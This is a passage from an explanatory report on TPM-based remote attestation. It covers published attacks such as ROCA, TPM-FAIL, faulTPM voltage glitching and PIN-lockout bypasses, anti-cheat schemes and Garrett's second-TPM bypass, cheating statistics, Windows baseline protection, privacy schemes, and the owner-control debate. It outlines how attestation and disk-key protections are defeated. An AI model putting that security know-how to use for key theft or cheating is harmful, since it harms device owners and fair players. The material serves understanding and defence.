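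For the network experiments, the researchers first wrote a simple server that signed whatever a client requested. They then attacked strongSwan, widely used virtual private network (VPN) software, by opening connections and timing the replies. The recovered key would let an attacker impersonate the VPN server. Both computers shared one fast switch, so the result applies better to an office network or a cloud provider's internal network than to the open internet. The researchers did not demonstrate a network attack on the STMicroelectronics chip.

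Intel learned of the flaw in February 2019, traced it to an outdated version of its cryptographic library, and released new firmware in November. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected TPM, which the researchers tested in September and could not break.

### Listening on the wires

A separate TPM chip exchanges data with the processor over wires on the motherboard. If a computer unlocks its disk without asking for a PIN, the TPM sends the disk key over those wires each time the computer starts. A thief with fairly cheap equipment can record the key, decrypt the disk and read any passwords on it.

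The attestation key never crosses the wires, so a thief who listens to them can't learn it and still needs the laptop's TPM to answer a new nonce. Requiring the right PIN before the TPM releases the disk key prevents the theft of that key, but somebody then has to type the PIN after every restart, which is awkward for a server.

### faulTPM: private keys from a disturbed processor

Firmware TPMs run inside the main processor and have no exposed wires to listen on, but they are vulnerable because they share a small security processor with other code. On AMD machines, that security processor encrypts the TPM's state with keys derived from a secret unique to each chip and stores the result in the motherboard's flash memory.

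In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues recovered the values needed to decrypt that state. They briefly lowered the voltage while the security processor was checking the key used to verify its firmware. When the timing was right, the processor accepted a false key and ran the researchers' code. The attack worked on all three systems they tried, a Lenovo laptop and a desktop motherboard tested with two different processors. The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for the test probes. With practice, they needed two to three hours to attack a new machine.

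The researchers recovered the TPM's whole stored state, including the keys that protect the blobs on the disk. With those keys, an attacker could decrypt the blobs without using the TPM, and so bypass its rules about register values and PINs. They tested this on disk encryption, not on attestation, but a private signing key in a blob has the same protection.

Software can limit the damage to an encrypted disk by using the PIN as part of the encryption. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, does this, so the attacker still has to guess the PIN. But the TPM no longer limits the rate of guessing, and a graphics processor can try about 1,000 PINs a second, which covers every four-digit PIN in ten seconds. A long passphrase would still protect the disk. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll used the PIN only as a condition for the TPM to check, so the attacker could get the disk key immediately,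 without the PIN. Jacob and colleagues proposed a fix to its maintainers.

Firmware updates could not repair the processors the researchers tested, because the fault affects code in read-only memory. The researchers expected a hardware fix in a later generation at the earliest. Intel had already added circuits to its equivalent component to detect such faults.

The attack can also happen in the supply chain, where someone who handles a laptop before delivery can extract the chip's secret and return the laptop. Later, they only need to read the flash memory again, perhaps through software alone, to decrypt whatever the new owner has stored in the TPM.

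### Which attackers could use them

ROCA required only a public key and money for computing, not access to the machine. TPM-FAIL required only software, which in some cases could run on another computer. An attacker could therefore have used either attack against many machines in a company without the owner's knowledge.

faulTPM needed the hardware in hand, which limits a thief to one machine at a time but is no obstacle for an owner who wants to deceive a service. AMD's older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors were easier targets. Jacob and colleagues extracted their secrets through a flaw in read-only code, without a voltage fault, and note that privileged software can sometimes make the necessary change to the flash memory. They had not worked out how those processors store the TPM's state, so the last step remained to be done.

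### What certification missed

ROCA and TPM-FAIL both affected certified products. Laboratories test security chips under Common Criteria, an international scheme that checks a product against a list of threats, and FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic modules. Infineon's faulty library was in devices certified under both, at Common Criteria level EAL 5+. The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at EAL 4+, under a profile that explicitly requires protection against timing attacks.

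The ROCA flaw was hard to see in any one key because the primes were genuine and of the right length, and the pattern showed only across many keys. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. FIPS 140-2 requires the numbers next to each prime to have a large prime factor, which gives manufacturers a reason to construct primes, but Nemec and colleagues think Infineon mostly wanted speed.

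The missed timing leak is harder to excuse because the evaluators were supposed to look for such leaks. Moghimi and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation instead of a single certificate, because attacks improve after a product has passed.

Certified chips seem to resist physical attack better. Jacob and colleagues knew of no attack that had exposed the full state of a separate TPM chip, and they preferred such chips to firmware TPMs for storing private keys.

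### Flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

Many manufacturers build their TPMs from sample code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes, so one mistake in that code can affect products from several companies. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-2884, that could let an ordinary program read data stored in the TPM or stop the TPM from working. Neowin's *AMD Ryzen 9000, 8000, 7000 CPUs have a vulnerable TPM-Pluton* traces the flaw to a missing check in a signing function and reports that a firmware fix was available.

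Two more flaws in the sample code became public on 11 August 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-6726, undermines credential activation, in which a TPM should release the server's secret only if it holds the attestation key that the server named. According to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), affected TPMs did not fully erase a key's details after unloading it, and could use the leftover name when checking for the named key. Malware with administrator rights could get a certificate for a false attestation key and then sign false quotes, without extracting any private key from the TPM.

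The other, CVE-2026-6727, is also a timing leak, but in RSA decryption. An attacker with similar rights could decrypt secrets meant for the endorsement key and, under some conditions, forge attestations.

CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected by both vulnerabilities. The center contacted 37 vendors, and the status of most, including Infineon, Nuvoton and Microsoft, was still unknown on 12 August. The open-source software TPM libtpms had already fixed the credential vulnerability while repairing a flaw catalogued in 2021.

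AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that AMD sent fixes to computer makers between May and August 2026, and owners then had to get the fixes from those makers. A company doesn't have to wait until every laptop is fixed, because the Trusted Computing Group describes a different enrolment exchange. Even if the TPM still has the flaw, the key this exchange exposes is one that comes from outside the TPM.

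In November 2026 researchers demonstrated attacks that bypass the limit TPMs place on wrong PINs. *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes them as physical attacks on AMD and some Intel PCs. At one guess every ten minutes, trying a million six-digit PINs takes 19 years. The attacks reduce this to 20 days, or about 1.7 seconds per guess, according to *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026). *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (Amir, 2026) notes that the 20 days is a calculated worst case. Affected AMD machines probably need new firmware, while those with vulnerable Winbond flash chips need new hardware. A recovered PIN lets a thief use one machine, but doesn't let other machines impersonate it.

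### One key, any number of copies

An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one healthy company laptop can use it in a short program on a thousand rented servers. Each server can then sign the laptop's approved register values without running the approved software. The enrolment list doesn't prevent this, because the laptop's key is on it.

The company can stop all the copies at once by revoking the right key. If the attacker has only the attestation key, replacing it with a new one from the same TPM is enough. If they have the endorsement key, they can enrol more attestation keys, so the company has to remove the endorsement key from its list. After a faulTPM attack, new keys on the same processor don't help for long, because the processor's secret can't change and anyone who knows it can decrypt the new keys from the flash memory.

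Keys affected by ROCA were unusually easy to identify for revocation, because a pattern in the public key showed that it was weak before anyone had misused it. Estonia's identity cards used the same library, and Nemec and colleagues found weak keys for more than half of the citizens they sampled. The authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

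A key extracted through timing or voltage faults has no such pattern, and its signatures are identical in form to the TPM's own, so it can't be revoked until somebody notices the theft. A service that accepts every genuine TPM has no enrolment list to edit, so it depends on the manufacturer to publish the revocation. The same is true of services that face leaked phone keys or keys extracted from server processors.

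## Online games: attestation when the machine's owner is the adversary

A game publisher has to assume that some of its players want to defeat its checks, whereas a company can usually assume that its staff don't. Some players pay for cheats and install them on purpose, and they have unlimited physical access to their own PCs.

*Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026), by Fortnite's publisher Epic Games, puts the market for cheats at a billion dollars. Sellers offer subscriptions and frequent updates, and buyers need little technical skill. One common kind of cheat aims the player's weapon. Another reads opponents' positions from the game's memory and shows them through walls. The server can't keep all those positions secret, because the player's PC needs them to draw the scene.

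Anti-cheat software runs beside the game and looks for programs that read or change its memory. On Windows, Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat does most of this with a kernel driver that starts and stops with the game. But a cheat that controls the kernel can feed false information to anything that runs on top of it. To detect that, the publisher needs evidence from outside the kernel, so several publishers now require a TPM.

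### Easy Anti-Cheat for Linux, version 2

The problem is worse on Linux, where anyone can build and run a modified kernel. Easy Anti-Cheat has supported Linux games since 2014 and Windows games running on Linux since 2021. Many developers left support for Windows games on Linux turned off because it protected their games less well than the Windows version did, and Epic kept Fortnite off Linux for the same reason.

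On 14 October 2026 Epic announced a new version for Linux that loads no kernel module of its own. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked them. These programs can detect when another program tries to access the game's memory. They are only as reliable as the kernel they run in, so most of Epic's requirements are meant to protect the kernel.

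The simplest way around eBPF monitoring is a modified kernel that returns false data. Epic accepts only kernels and kernel modules (code loaded into a running kernel) that are signed with a key on its list. Most Linux drivers come with the kernel and already have the distribution's signature. Drivers that don't come with the kernel, such as NVIDIA's graphics drivers, also need an accepted signature.

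Epic requires secure boot to check those signatures. Secure boot also blocks cheats that load before the operating system. However, the owner of a PC can usually add their own key to the firmware's list, sign a modified kernel with it, and start that kernel with secure boot switched on. Epic therefore also requires measured boot, which records the keys the PC used, and a TPM, which protects that record. Anti-cheat software can use the record to find out what ran at start-up without having to run at start-up itself.

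Linux can also replace its kernel without restarting the PC, using a feature called kexec. The boot registers would then still describe the first kernel while the second one ran. Players have to disable kexec, according to the Russian news report *Epic Games переделывает античит и планирует обеспечить запуск Fortnite под линуксом* (2026).

A player is normally the administrator of the PC, and a Linux administrator can load unsigned kernel modules or write directly into physical memory. Epic requires a setting called kernel lockdown, in "integrity" mode, which blocks both. The Russian report lists one more requirement, a security module that lets eBPF programs control access to the game's memory.

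Some cheats run on a second PC and put no software on the gaming PC. Easy Anti-Cheat's *Additional Security Requirements* describes add-in cards that read the game's memory directly and send it to the second PC. The defence is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that lets the operating system limit which parts of memory each device can reach. Epic requires it on everything except handheld consoles, presumably because handhelds have no slot for such a card.

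On Windows, Easy Anti-Cheat compares the boot log with the TPM's registers and removes players if the two don't match. Each game's developer decides whether such rules apply to all players, only to competitive modes, or only to accounts that look risky.

### The list of accepted keys

Fortnite won't run on a Linux distribution whose signing key isn't on Epic's list, even if the system has no cheats on it. It also won't run for a player who compiles their own kernel for a harmless reason, because the check can't distinguish that player from a cheater. Epic maintains the list for now, but it hopes to make the list open source and has invited distributions to apply.

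The Fortnite beta opened on Linux on 2 December. Epic Games had by then tested Bazzite, CachyOS, Fedora, Omarchy and Ubuntu, according to its *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026). The beta still excludes Valve's handheld Steam Deck, the most popular Linux gaming device. Epic wants Valve to support secure boot on the Steam Deck and sign its operating system, or help find another solution. Linux players also can't enter tournaments, which Epic says have special integrity requirements that the new version doesn't yet support.

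### A second TPM for $20

Matthew Garrett, a security developer who works on Linux and firmware, replied to Epic's announcement the next day in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* (2026). He objected that Epic can't tell whether the measurements it receives describe the player's PC. There are two ways to exploit this, and both need physical access, which a player has.

The first is to reset the TPM. On many desktop motherboards, the TPM is a small plug-in module that the owner can reset while the PC keeps running. A modified kernel can then fill the cleared registers with the published measurements of approved software, as on the Surface Pro 3, and the TPM will sign them. Fedorkow and colleagues' rule against such resets in network equipment is meant to prevent this.

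The second way works even if the TPM is soldered to the motherboard or built into the processor. The player connects another TPM and has the modified kernel send the game's requests to that one. Garrett puts the cost at about $20. The built-in TPM still holds a true record of the modified kernel, but the game never receives it.

The manufacturer's certificate shows Epic's server that a quote comes from a real TPM, but not which PC the TPM is in. A cheater can therefore send a quote from a second TPM on the same desk, which is a form of Parno's cuckoo attack. A company can defeat this attack by enrolling each machine before issuing it, but Epic has no contact with a player's PC before the player first logs in. Recording the TPM at that login wouldn't help much, since a cheater could use the substitute from the start. Garrett concludes that remote attestation on PCs works poorly wherever nobody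 can match TPMs to systems, "which is basically everywhere except enterprises".

A false quote also undermines the other requirements. The server learns about the kernel's signature from the boot record, and a modified kernel that passes that check can falsely report that lockdown and the IOMMU are on.

Garrett based his argument on an announcement, before players could use the system, and described no test against it. But the argument depends only on how TPMs and their certificates work, so it is hard to see how Epic could remove the problem entirely. Epic could perhaps make the attack more expensive by accepting only TPMs built into processors, whose certificates come from companies such as Intel and AMD. A cheap module would then fail, and a cheater would have to borrow quotes from a second PC or extract a key from a processor, as Jacob and colleagues did with $195 of equipment. But honest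 players with separate TPM chips would also lose access.

### What a ban costs

Garrett concedes that the scheme may still be good enough in practice. If the publisher catches a cheater by other means, for example from the way the player aims, it can ban the TPM that signed the PC's attestation, and the cheater has to buy another TPM.

This matters because most identities on a PC are free to replace. A banned player of a free game can open a new account. Publishers therefore ban hardware, which they recognise by details such as serial numbers, but cheaters use "spoofing" software to report different numbers. An endorsement key is harder to fake because the manufacturer has certified it. The Trusted Computing Group suggests using TPMs to stop banned cheaters from passing off an old PC as a new one. *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), from Call of Duty publisher Activision, makes a similar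 case for locking login credentials to the TPM.

How much bans hurt a cheater depends on how often they happen. Suppose the cheater plays a free game for 60 hours a month and has to buy a $20 replacement TPM after each ban.

| Average play before a ban | Bans per month | Monthly cost with spoofed serial numbers | Monthly cost with replacement TPMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 20 | $0 | $400 |
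| 10 hours | 6 | $0 | $120 |
| 60 hours | 1 | $0 | $20 |

Few people would keep buying new TPMs if they were banned 20 times a month, but at one ban a month the TPM probably costs less than the cheat. So the hardware identity makes detection more effective but can't replace it. After the first ban, a replacement may cost less than $20, because the cheater can keep the parts that connect the TPM to the PC.

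A ban from a $70 game already costs the player $70 for a new copy, and the TPM raises that to $90. The TPM makes more difference in free games such as Fortnite, where a ban would otherwise cost the player nothing.

All of this assumes that the server requires a manufacturer's certificate. If it accepts an emulated TPM, a new identity is free again and the last column of the table falls to zero. A seller could spread the cost by letting customers borrow quotes from a shared TPM. Fifty customers sharing a $20 module would pay 40 cents each, but the publisher might notice that their accounts have the same key, and could then remove them all with one ban.

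Hardware bans can also affect the wrong person. The ban stays with the TPM when the owner sells the PC, and it applies to everyone who shares the machine.

A reader commenting on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, similarly argues on economic grounds that secure boot doesn't need to be perfect if it is one of many layers that make cheating awkward for players and less profitable for cheat sellers.

### What the Windows games require

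Valorant, a shooter from Riot Games, was among the first games to use a kernel anti-cheat driver and also require secure boot and TPM 2.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat Secure Boot requirement could kill its Steam Deck*. Another LWN reader wrote that Valorant uses TPM attestation "to some extent". FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, checks the boot chain and system memory, according to its *Windows Security Requirements FAQ*.

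Activision required a TPM and secure boot for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 when the game launched in November 2025, and soon extended the rule to its free game, Warzone. It has been unusually open about how it checks. It uses Microsoft's Azure Attestation service to examine the evidence from the player's PC, which makes Microsoft the verifier and Activision the relying party. Some games instead rely on the PC's own report of whether its security features are on, which a tampered PC can falsify.

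At first Activision used this service for ranked matches. Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail have been limited to one playlist in each game and can't be matched with players on compliant PCs or consoles, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026). If one member of a party fails, the whole party does. Restricting these players rather than shutting them out seems sensible, because Activision admits that some PCs fail through no fault of their owners. For example, certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware can return an error during attestation, and the owner has to update the PC's firmware.

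Microsoft's service doesn't clearly resolve Garrett's objection, since a certificate for a Windows PC's TPM doesn't identify the PC either. Techopedia reports that after claims of a bypass spread online, Activision said Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability.

Battlefield 6, from Electronic Arts (EA), has required secure boot since its launch in October 2025. It also listed TPM 2.0 as a requirement, but EA made exceptions for players whose motherboards had faulty TPM support. Cheat makers later exploited those exceptions.

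### What happened to cheating

Nearly all the figures on cheating come from the publishers, who have games to sell, and a cheater whom nobody suspects isn't in them.

Activision said it stopped 97% of cheaters in the Black Ops 7 beta in October 2025 within 30 minutes of their first sign-in, and that fewer than 1% got into a match, as GamingBolt's *Call of Duty* (2025) reported. PC Gamer's *Activision claims 97% of cheaters it catches in Call of Duty* describes the 97% more precisely, as a share of the cheaters Activision caught. GamesBeat's *Activision says its anti-cheat worked for Call of Duty* adds that nearly 99% of matches were free of cheaters by the end of the beta, and that the median cheater lasted three matches before detection. That median is hard to reconcile with fewer than 1% reaching a match, unless it excludes cheaters who were stopped before they could play. None of these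 figures compares PCs with and without a TPM.

EA's figures are more useful because it publishes them monthly. Its main measure is the share of matches affected by at least one suspected cheater. A small number of cheaters can raise this share substantially. If one player in a thousand cheats, the chance that a 64-player match includes at least one cheater is 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%.

A post about *Battlefield 6* by EA_Leeuw, one of EA's community managers, put the share of matches affected by cheating at about 2% in the week after launch. During the earlier open beta, the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%, while the share of players using secure boot rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. EA was also banning tens of thousands of cheaters then, so the improvement can't all be attributed to secure boot. The post says that secure boot "isn't a silver bullet" and that cheaters can get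 around it, but that their attempts often help EA find them. Tom's Hardware reports that EA said its anti-cheat software had halved the share of affected matches in the older *Battlefield 2042*. That result was for the whole anti-cheat system, so it doesn't show what a TPM adds.

The clearest sign that the TPM rule matters comes from May 2026. EA had saved up several new detection features and switched them all on when ranked play began on 12 May. The share of affected matches fell from a peak of 5.61% on 11 May to 3.14% by 19 May. Then, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), most cheat makers began to spoof or emulate a compliant TPM, which got their customers past some of the new features. By the end of the month, the share had risen to 5.09%.

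EA decided to withdraw its exceptions after giving players several weeks of warnings, and accepted that cheating would probably rise in the meantime. It also changed how it measured cheating, because players' reports of highly skilled opponents, especially helicopter pilots and other vehicle crews, had inflated the figures. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%*, reports that the new definition cut June's closing figure from 6.59% to 4.62%, so the months before and after the change are hard to compare.

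Strict enforcement began at the end of August. The later figures in the table come from Kicevski's *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (2026) and *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Matches affected | TPM rule at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 May | 5.61% | Exceptions allowed |
| 19 May | 3.14% | Exceptions allowed, new detections on |
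| End of May | 5.09% | Exceptions allowed, cheats now faking a TPM |
| End of June | 6.59% (new definition: 4.62%) | Exceptions allowed |
| 25 August | 2.89% | Warnings only |
| 10 September | 3.27% | Strict enforcement |
| End of September | 3.41% | Strict enforcement |

EA had expected enforcement to help, but the table shows no obvious benefit. The share had already fallen from 4.64% at the start of August to 2.89% on 25 August, before enforcement began, and in September it stayed between 3.27% and 3.64%. Some cheaters may have left during the weeks of warnings. Enforcement may also have prevented a rebound like the one in May, when the share rose by almost two percentage points in under two weeks. EA credited detection methods it had added during the season with steadying the rate. To isolate the effect of the TPM rule, EA would have had to enforce it for some players and not for others.

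Two of EA's other measures are less informative than they seem. EA blocked 327,756 attempts to cheat or tamper in August and 439,945 in September, a rise of 34%, but better detection and more cheating would both raise that number. EA also tracks the proportion of cheat products and sellers that have had a failure, a detection notice or downtime. That proportion barely changed while cheating apparently tripled. It was 96.3% soon after launch, when cheating affected about 2% of matches, and 95.5% in June, when EA's figure for affected matches was 6.59%.

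Enforcement also inconvenienced some honest players. EA said that 98.76% of players already complied, and that most of the remaining 1.24% were faking compliance or had some link to cheating or bots. But "most" could mean just over half, so for every million accounts, up to about 6,200 people who hadn't cheated could have needed a firmware update to play.

### Cheats that leave the PC untouched

Cheat makers have other options when a TPM check hinders them. Activision sent legal letters to several, and Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta* reports that some withdrew their products while others continued under new names.

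A player can also cheat from outside the PC. Devices such as the Cronus Zen sit between the controller and the machine and automate difficult inputs, for example by correcting a gun's recoil. The PC is running only approved software, so its quote is accurate and the cheat still works. Activision looks for inputs beyond normal human ability. It starts with warnings and temporary bans, partly because ordinary shops sell these devices and some buyers may think they are allowed. It says nearly two-thirds of temporarily banned players didn't use the devices again after returning.

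Cloud gaming provides another way around attestation, because the game runs on a provider's server and the customer sends only inputs. In June 2026 EA reported that illicit services were using it to run bots, which are software agents that play without a person, in Battlefield 6. Some bots advertised cheats, and others sabotaged their own team or gave easy kills to paying customers. Attesting the provider's server wouldn't expose the bots, because nobody has tampered with the server. EA instead trained detection models on the accounts' behaviour.

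## Windows baseline protection: who decides what a PC may run

Game publishers have mostly built their own checks of players' PCs. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a standard check that any Windows 11 program can use, including games, password managers and exam software. The feature, Windows baseline protection, combines eight existing protections into a single pass-or-fail result, according to Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026). People who test early versions of Windows can already try it, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

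### Eight protections, one result

To pass the first version, a PC needs a security processor and secure boot. It must use virtualisation to isolate critical processes, and memory integrity to keep malicious code out of protected parts of Windows. It may load only drivers that are signed, meet Microsoft's certification rules and have no known vulnerability. The eighth requirement prevents anyone from using kernel debugging tools to get around the others.

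Windows works out the result at start-up from the TPM's measurements. Nobody can turn off any of the protections without restarting the PC, so a program needs to ask for it only once.

A PC fails if it lacks any of the eight protections. If each protection were on in 95% of PCs, independently of the others, only 0.95^8, or about 66%, would pass. Assuming independence probably underestimates the real share, because a PC with one protection on usually has others on too.

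Some PCs will fail because their users followed Microsoft's own advice. In 2022 the company suggested that players turn off memory integrity to make games run faster, as TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) points out. Windows began turning it on automatically in October 2026, but not on PCs whose users had turned it off by hand. PCs will also fail if their users switched off secure boot to run Linux beside Windows. A button in the Windows settings turns on most of the missing protections, but the user has to enable secure boot in the firmware menu.

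### Three forms of answer

A program can check whether the PC passes and get a yes or no. It can also request a list of the missing protections to show the user what to fix. Windows on the PC itself produces both answers, so a tampered copy of Windows could return false ones.

In the third form, Windows supplies a signed token backed by the security hardware, and the developer's server checks it. The server makes the decision, so editing the program on the PC to ignore a failed check doesn't help. A cheater might still try to obtain a token from a second PC that passes. Garrett raised this objection to Epic's Linux scheme, and it applies to any token that isn't tied to the PC in use.

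Microsoft has offered attestation to companies for years. *Control the health of Windows devices* describes a Microsoft cloud service that examines a PC's boot measurements and returns an encrypted health report, which a company's management system can use. Baseline protection makes a similar check available to any developer, even for PCs the developer's company doesn't own. Killian (2026), in *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*, reports that Microsoft is encouraging developers to replace their own security checks with it and gives games and financial applications as examples.

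The early testers are Adobe, the game service Battle.net, the password manager 1Password, the launcher Raycast and the exam software maker Schoolyear. None of them has announced plans to lock out PCs that fail. Each developer will decide whether a failure leads to a warning, fewer features or a refusal. TechSpot expects more developers to ask for the result now that they don't have to build the check themselves.

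The baseline's requirements cover the hardware, kernel and drivers, so a pass is little evidence of what ordinary programs a PC runs. A PC running a bot as a normal program can pass. In February, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) set out a broader plan for Windows to run only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators could override this. If a later version of the baseline also required app signing, anyone who overrode the default to run an unsigned program could lose access to services that require a pass.

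### Why a service wants more than the user's word

Exams are one of the best cases for attestation. A student who wants to cheat could modify Windows so that the exam program can't see another program running, and is unlikely to admit it if asked. Schoolyear checks the student's PC against the baseline before the exam starts. WinFuture's *Baseline Protection* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the student's device is adequately protected. The check can't detect a phone beside the keyboard, so the school still needs some supervision.

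A bank's customers are usually honest but may not know their PCs are infected. Malware in the kernel can hide from the customer and change the account number in a payment. If the bank has to refund the loss, it too has a reason to want evidence about the PC. In online games, a false report about one player's PC harms the other players, who cannot inspect that PC themselves.

Defenders can also argue that attestation leaves owners free to run any program they like, while each service decides which machines to deal with. A single pass-or-fail result also reveals less about a PC than a scan of its files and drivers would, so users may gain some privacy if developers do drop their own checks in favour of Microsoft's.

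### The owner's objection

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, asked whom a computer should take its orders from. He was writing about Palladium, a Microsoft plan for what the industry called trusted computing. He argued that media and computer companies meant to make people's computers obey the companies instead of their owners.

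For attestation, the TPM protects its key even from the owner who bought it, so that a stranger can rely on what it signs. The owner can't make it sign a false record, even to get around a rule they consider unfair. Hackaday's *Forced E-Waste PCs And The Case Of Windows 11's Trusted Platform* (2025) objects that the user has no part in the chain of validation. The GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* rules out any "disloyal communication" by a computer, and a report that leads a service to deny the owner access seems to qualify.

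Stallman also warned, in the essay reprinted in Help Net Security's *Can you trust your computer?*, that the terms can change once people depend on a program. This closely fits baseline protection, because Microsoft calls the present requirements a floor and intends to add more in later versions. A PC that passes in 2027 could fail a later version even if its owner changes nothing. Microsoft numbers the versions so that everyone knows which requirements a PC has met, but if a service starts to require the newest version, the owner has to meet it or stop using the service.

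Stallman's remedy in 2002 was to use GNU/Linux or another free system and avoid proprietary programs. Attestation weakens that remedy, because a service can refuse a free system however well it works. In a later note, quoted by the forum user audaxdreik, Stallman wrote that TPM 2.0 had made the threat "terrifyingly real". Earlier, when Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a TPM, the security research blog secret club (2021) argued that plans like Palladium had stayed dormant because too few PCs had suitable hardware. It cited phones as a warning of what might follow, since Apple and Google had removed a WikiLeaks app from their stores.

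A Linux PC can have secure boot, a locked-down kernel and protection against rogue add-in cards, but it can't pass a test that requires Windows-certified drivers. This matters little for a program written only for Windows, since most Linux users couldn't run it anyway. It would matter more if a website or a bank required the same token. A developer could write a second check for Linux, as Epic did, but would then have to decide which Linux signing keys to accept.

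Microsoft also gains a form of veto over other companies' products. It writes the requirements, certifies the drivers and decides which drivers are too vulnerable to load. If it refuses to certify a small company's driver, a PC that needs the driver can't pass attestation, and the owner may have to choose between using the device and playing a game that requires attestation. Microsoft has good security reasons for some refusals, because attackers use vulnerable drivers to take over the kernel, but an owner who disagrees with a decision can't overrule it and still pass.

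Some critics doubt that more user control would solve the problem. In *User control is also the wrong way for Windows*, Förster calls the security plans Microsoft announced in February questionable at best and possibly counterproductive.

The defenders' point about free choice is strongest where the owner can easily go elsewhere, as a player can by picking another game. Students can't choose a different final exam, but a school could lend laptops to those whose own PCs fail the check. Nobody would have to change their own PC, and the school would get better evidence because it could record each laptop's TPM in advance, as a company does.

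### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A web page would ask the browser for a token, and the browser would pass the request to an attester, such as the maker of the operating system. The attester would judge whether the device and browser were genuine and sign its verdict together with a value tied to the page's request. The website's server would then check the signature. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in web games.

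The proposal met strong opposition that summer, including from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. The web is supposed to work with any browser that follows its standards, and critics feared that websites would admit only browsers approved by a few large companies. Without approval, a new browser might be unable to attract the users it needed to get approved. Google's ownership of the most widely used browser and a large advertising business made the fear worse.

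The engineers had considered a safeguard called a holdback, in which the browser would withhold the token in a small share of cases. If the share were 5%, a shop with a million customers would lose 50,000 by turning away everyone without a token, so it would have a strong reason to keep serving browsers that couldn't attest. The shop could still use the tokens to estimate how much of its traffic came from bots.

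A holdback wouldn't work for an exam, though, or for any other service that needs a dependable check on every visitor. If 5% of honest students had no token, the exam provider would have to admit people without one, and a cheating student could claim to be one of the 5%.

Google withdrew the proposal in November 2023 and said it would instead test a narrower version for media players inside Android apps. Attestation remained on the web through Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, which let a website accept a device maker's assurance instead of asking visitors to solve a puzzle to show they are human. Apple's system drew far less protest, perhaps because Safari had a smaller market share.

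### A key that every service would recognise

A fixed endorsement key would let any services that saw it track a PC across them. A bank, a game publisher and a newspaper could combine their records of the PC, even if its owner used a different name with each and had reinstalled Windows in between.

An intermediary called a privacy certificate authority can prevent this. It checks a new attestation key through credential activation, then certifies the key without naming the TPM. If the PC uses one attestation key for the bank and another for the game, the two companies see unrelated keys.

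The authority can still link a PC's keys, because it sees the PC's endorsement key each time it issues a certificate. If it keeps records, an employee, a court or an intruder could use them to identify the PC behind any certificate. The authority also has to be online whenever a PC needs a new certificate. Windows PCs normally get these certificates from a Microsoft cloud service. If baseline tokens depend on the same service, Microsoft will be able to link a PC's keys even where developers can't.

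### Direct Anonymous Attestation

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004. It lets a TPM prove that it belongs to a group of genuine TPMs without showing which one it is, so nobody has to trust an authority to keep the TPM's identity secret.

1. The TPM picks a secret number, f. An issuer, such as the TPM's manufacturer, checks the endorsement key and signs f without seeing it. This signature is the TPM's membership credential.
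2. When a service asks for proof, the PC disguises the credential with fresh random numbers, so that it looks different every time.
3. The TPM and the PC together produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the TPM knows a number signed by the issuer but doesn't reveal the number or the signature.
4. The TPM also computes a pseudonym from f and a public number B, called the base, and proves that it used the same f: `pseudonym = B^f mod p`

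The issuer takes part only in the first step. Even if it later compares all its records with the services' records, it can't tell which TPM made a given proof.

Whether a service can recognise a returning TPM depends on the base. If the PC picks a random base each time, two visits to the same service look like they came from different machines. If the base is derived from the service's name, the TPM's pseudonym stays the same at that service but differs at other services.

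In a toy version with p = 101, suppose a TPM's secret is 12, the bank's base is 2 and the game's base is 3. The bank sees 56, the remainder when 2^12 = 4,096 is divided by 101. The game sees 80, the remainder when 3^12 = 531,441 is divided by 101. With such small numbers, either company could find the secret by trying every possibility. With numbers of realistic size, they have no practical way to discover that the two remainders came from the same TPM.

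The Trusted Computing Group included DAA in its TPM specification, but services have rarely used it. WebAuthn, the passkey standard, offered it as a way to attest devices in its first version and dropped it in the second. DAA is harder to implement than an ordinary signature, and a company that checks its own laptops wants to identify them anyway.

Even when a PC uses an anonymous key, a service can see its internet address and the account name. The clock in a TPM quote, which helps a verifier notice a restored snapshot, could also help two services match their records of that PC.

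### One extracted key, a thousand anonymous machines

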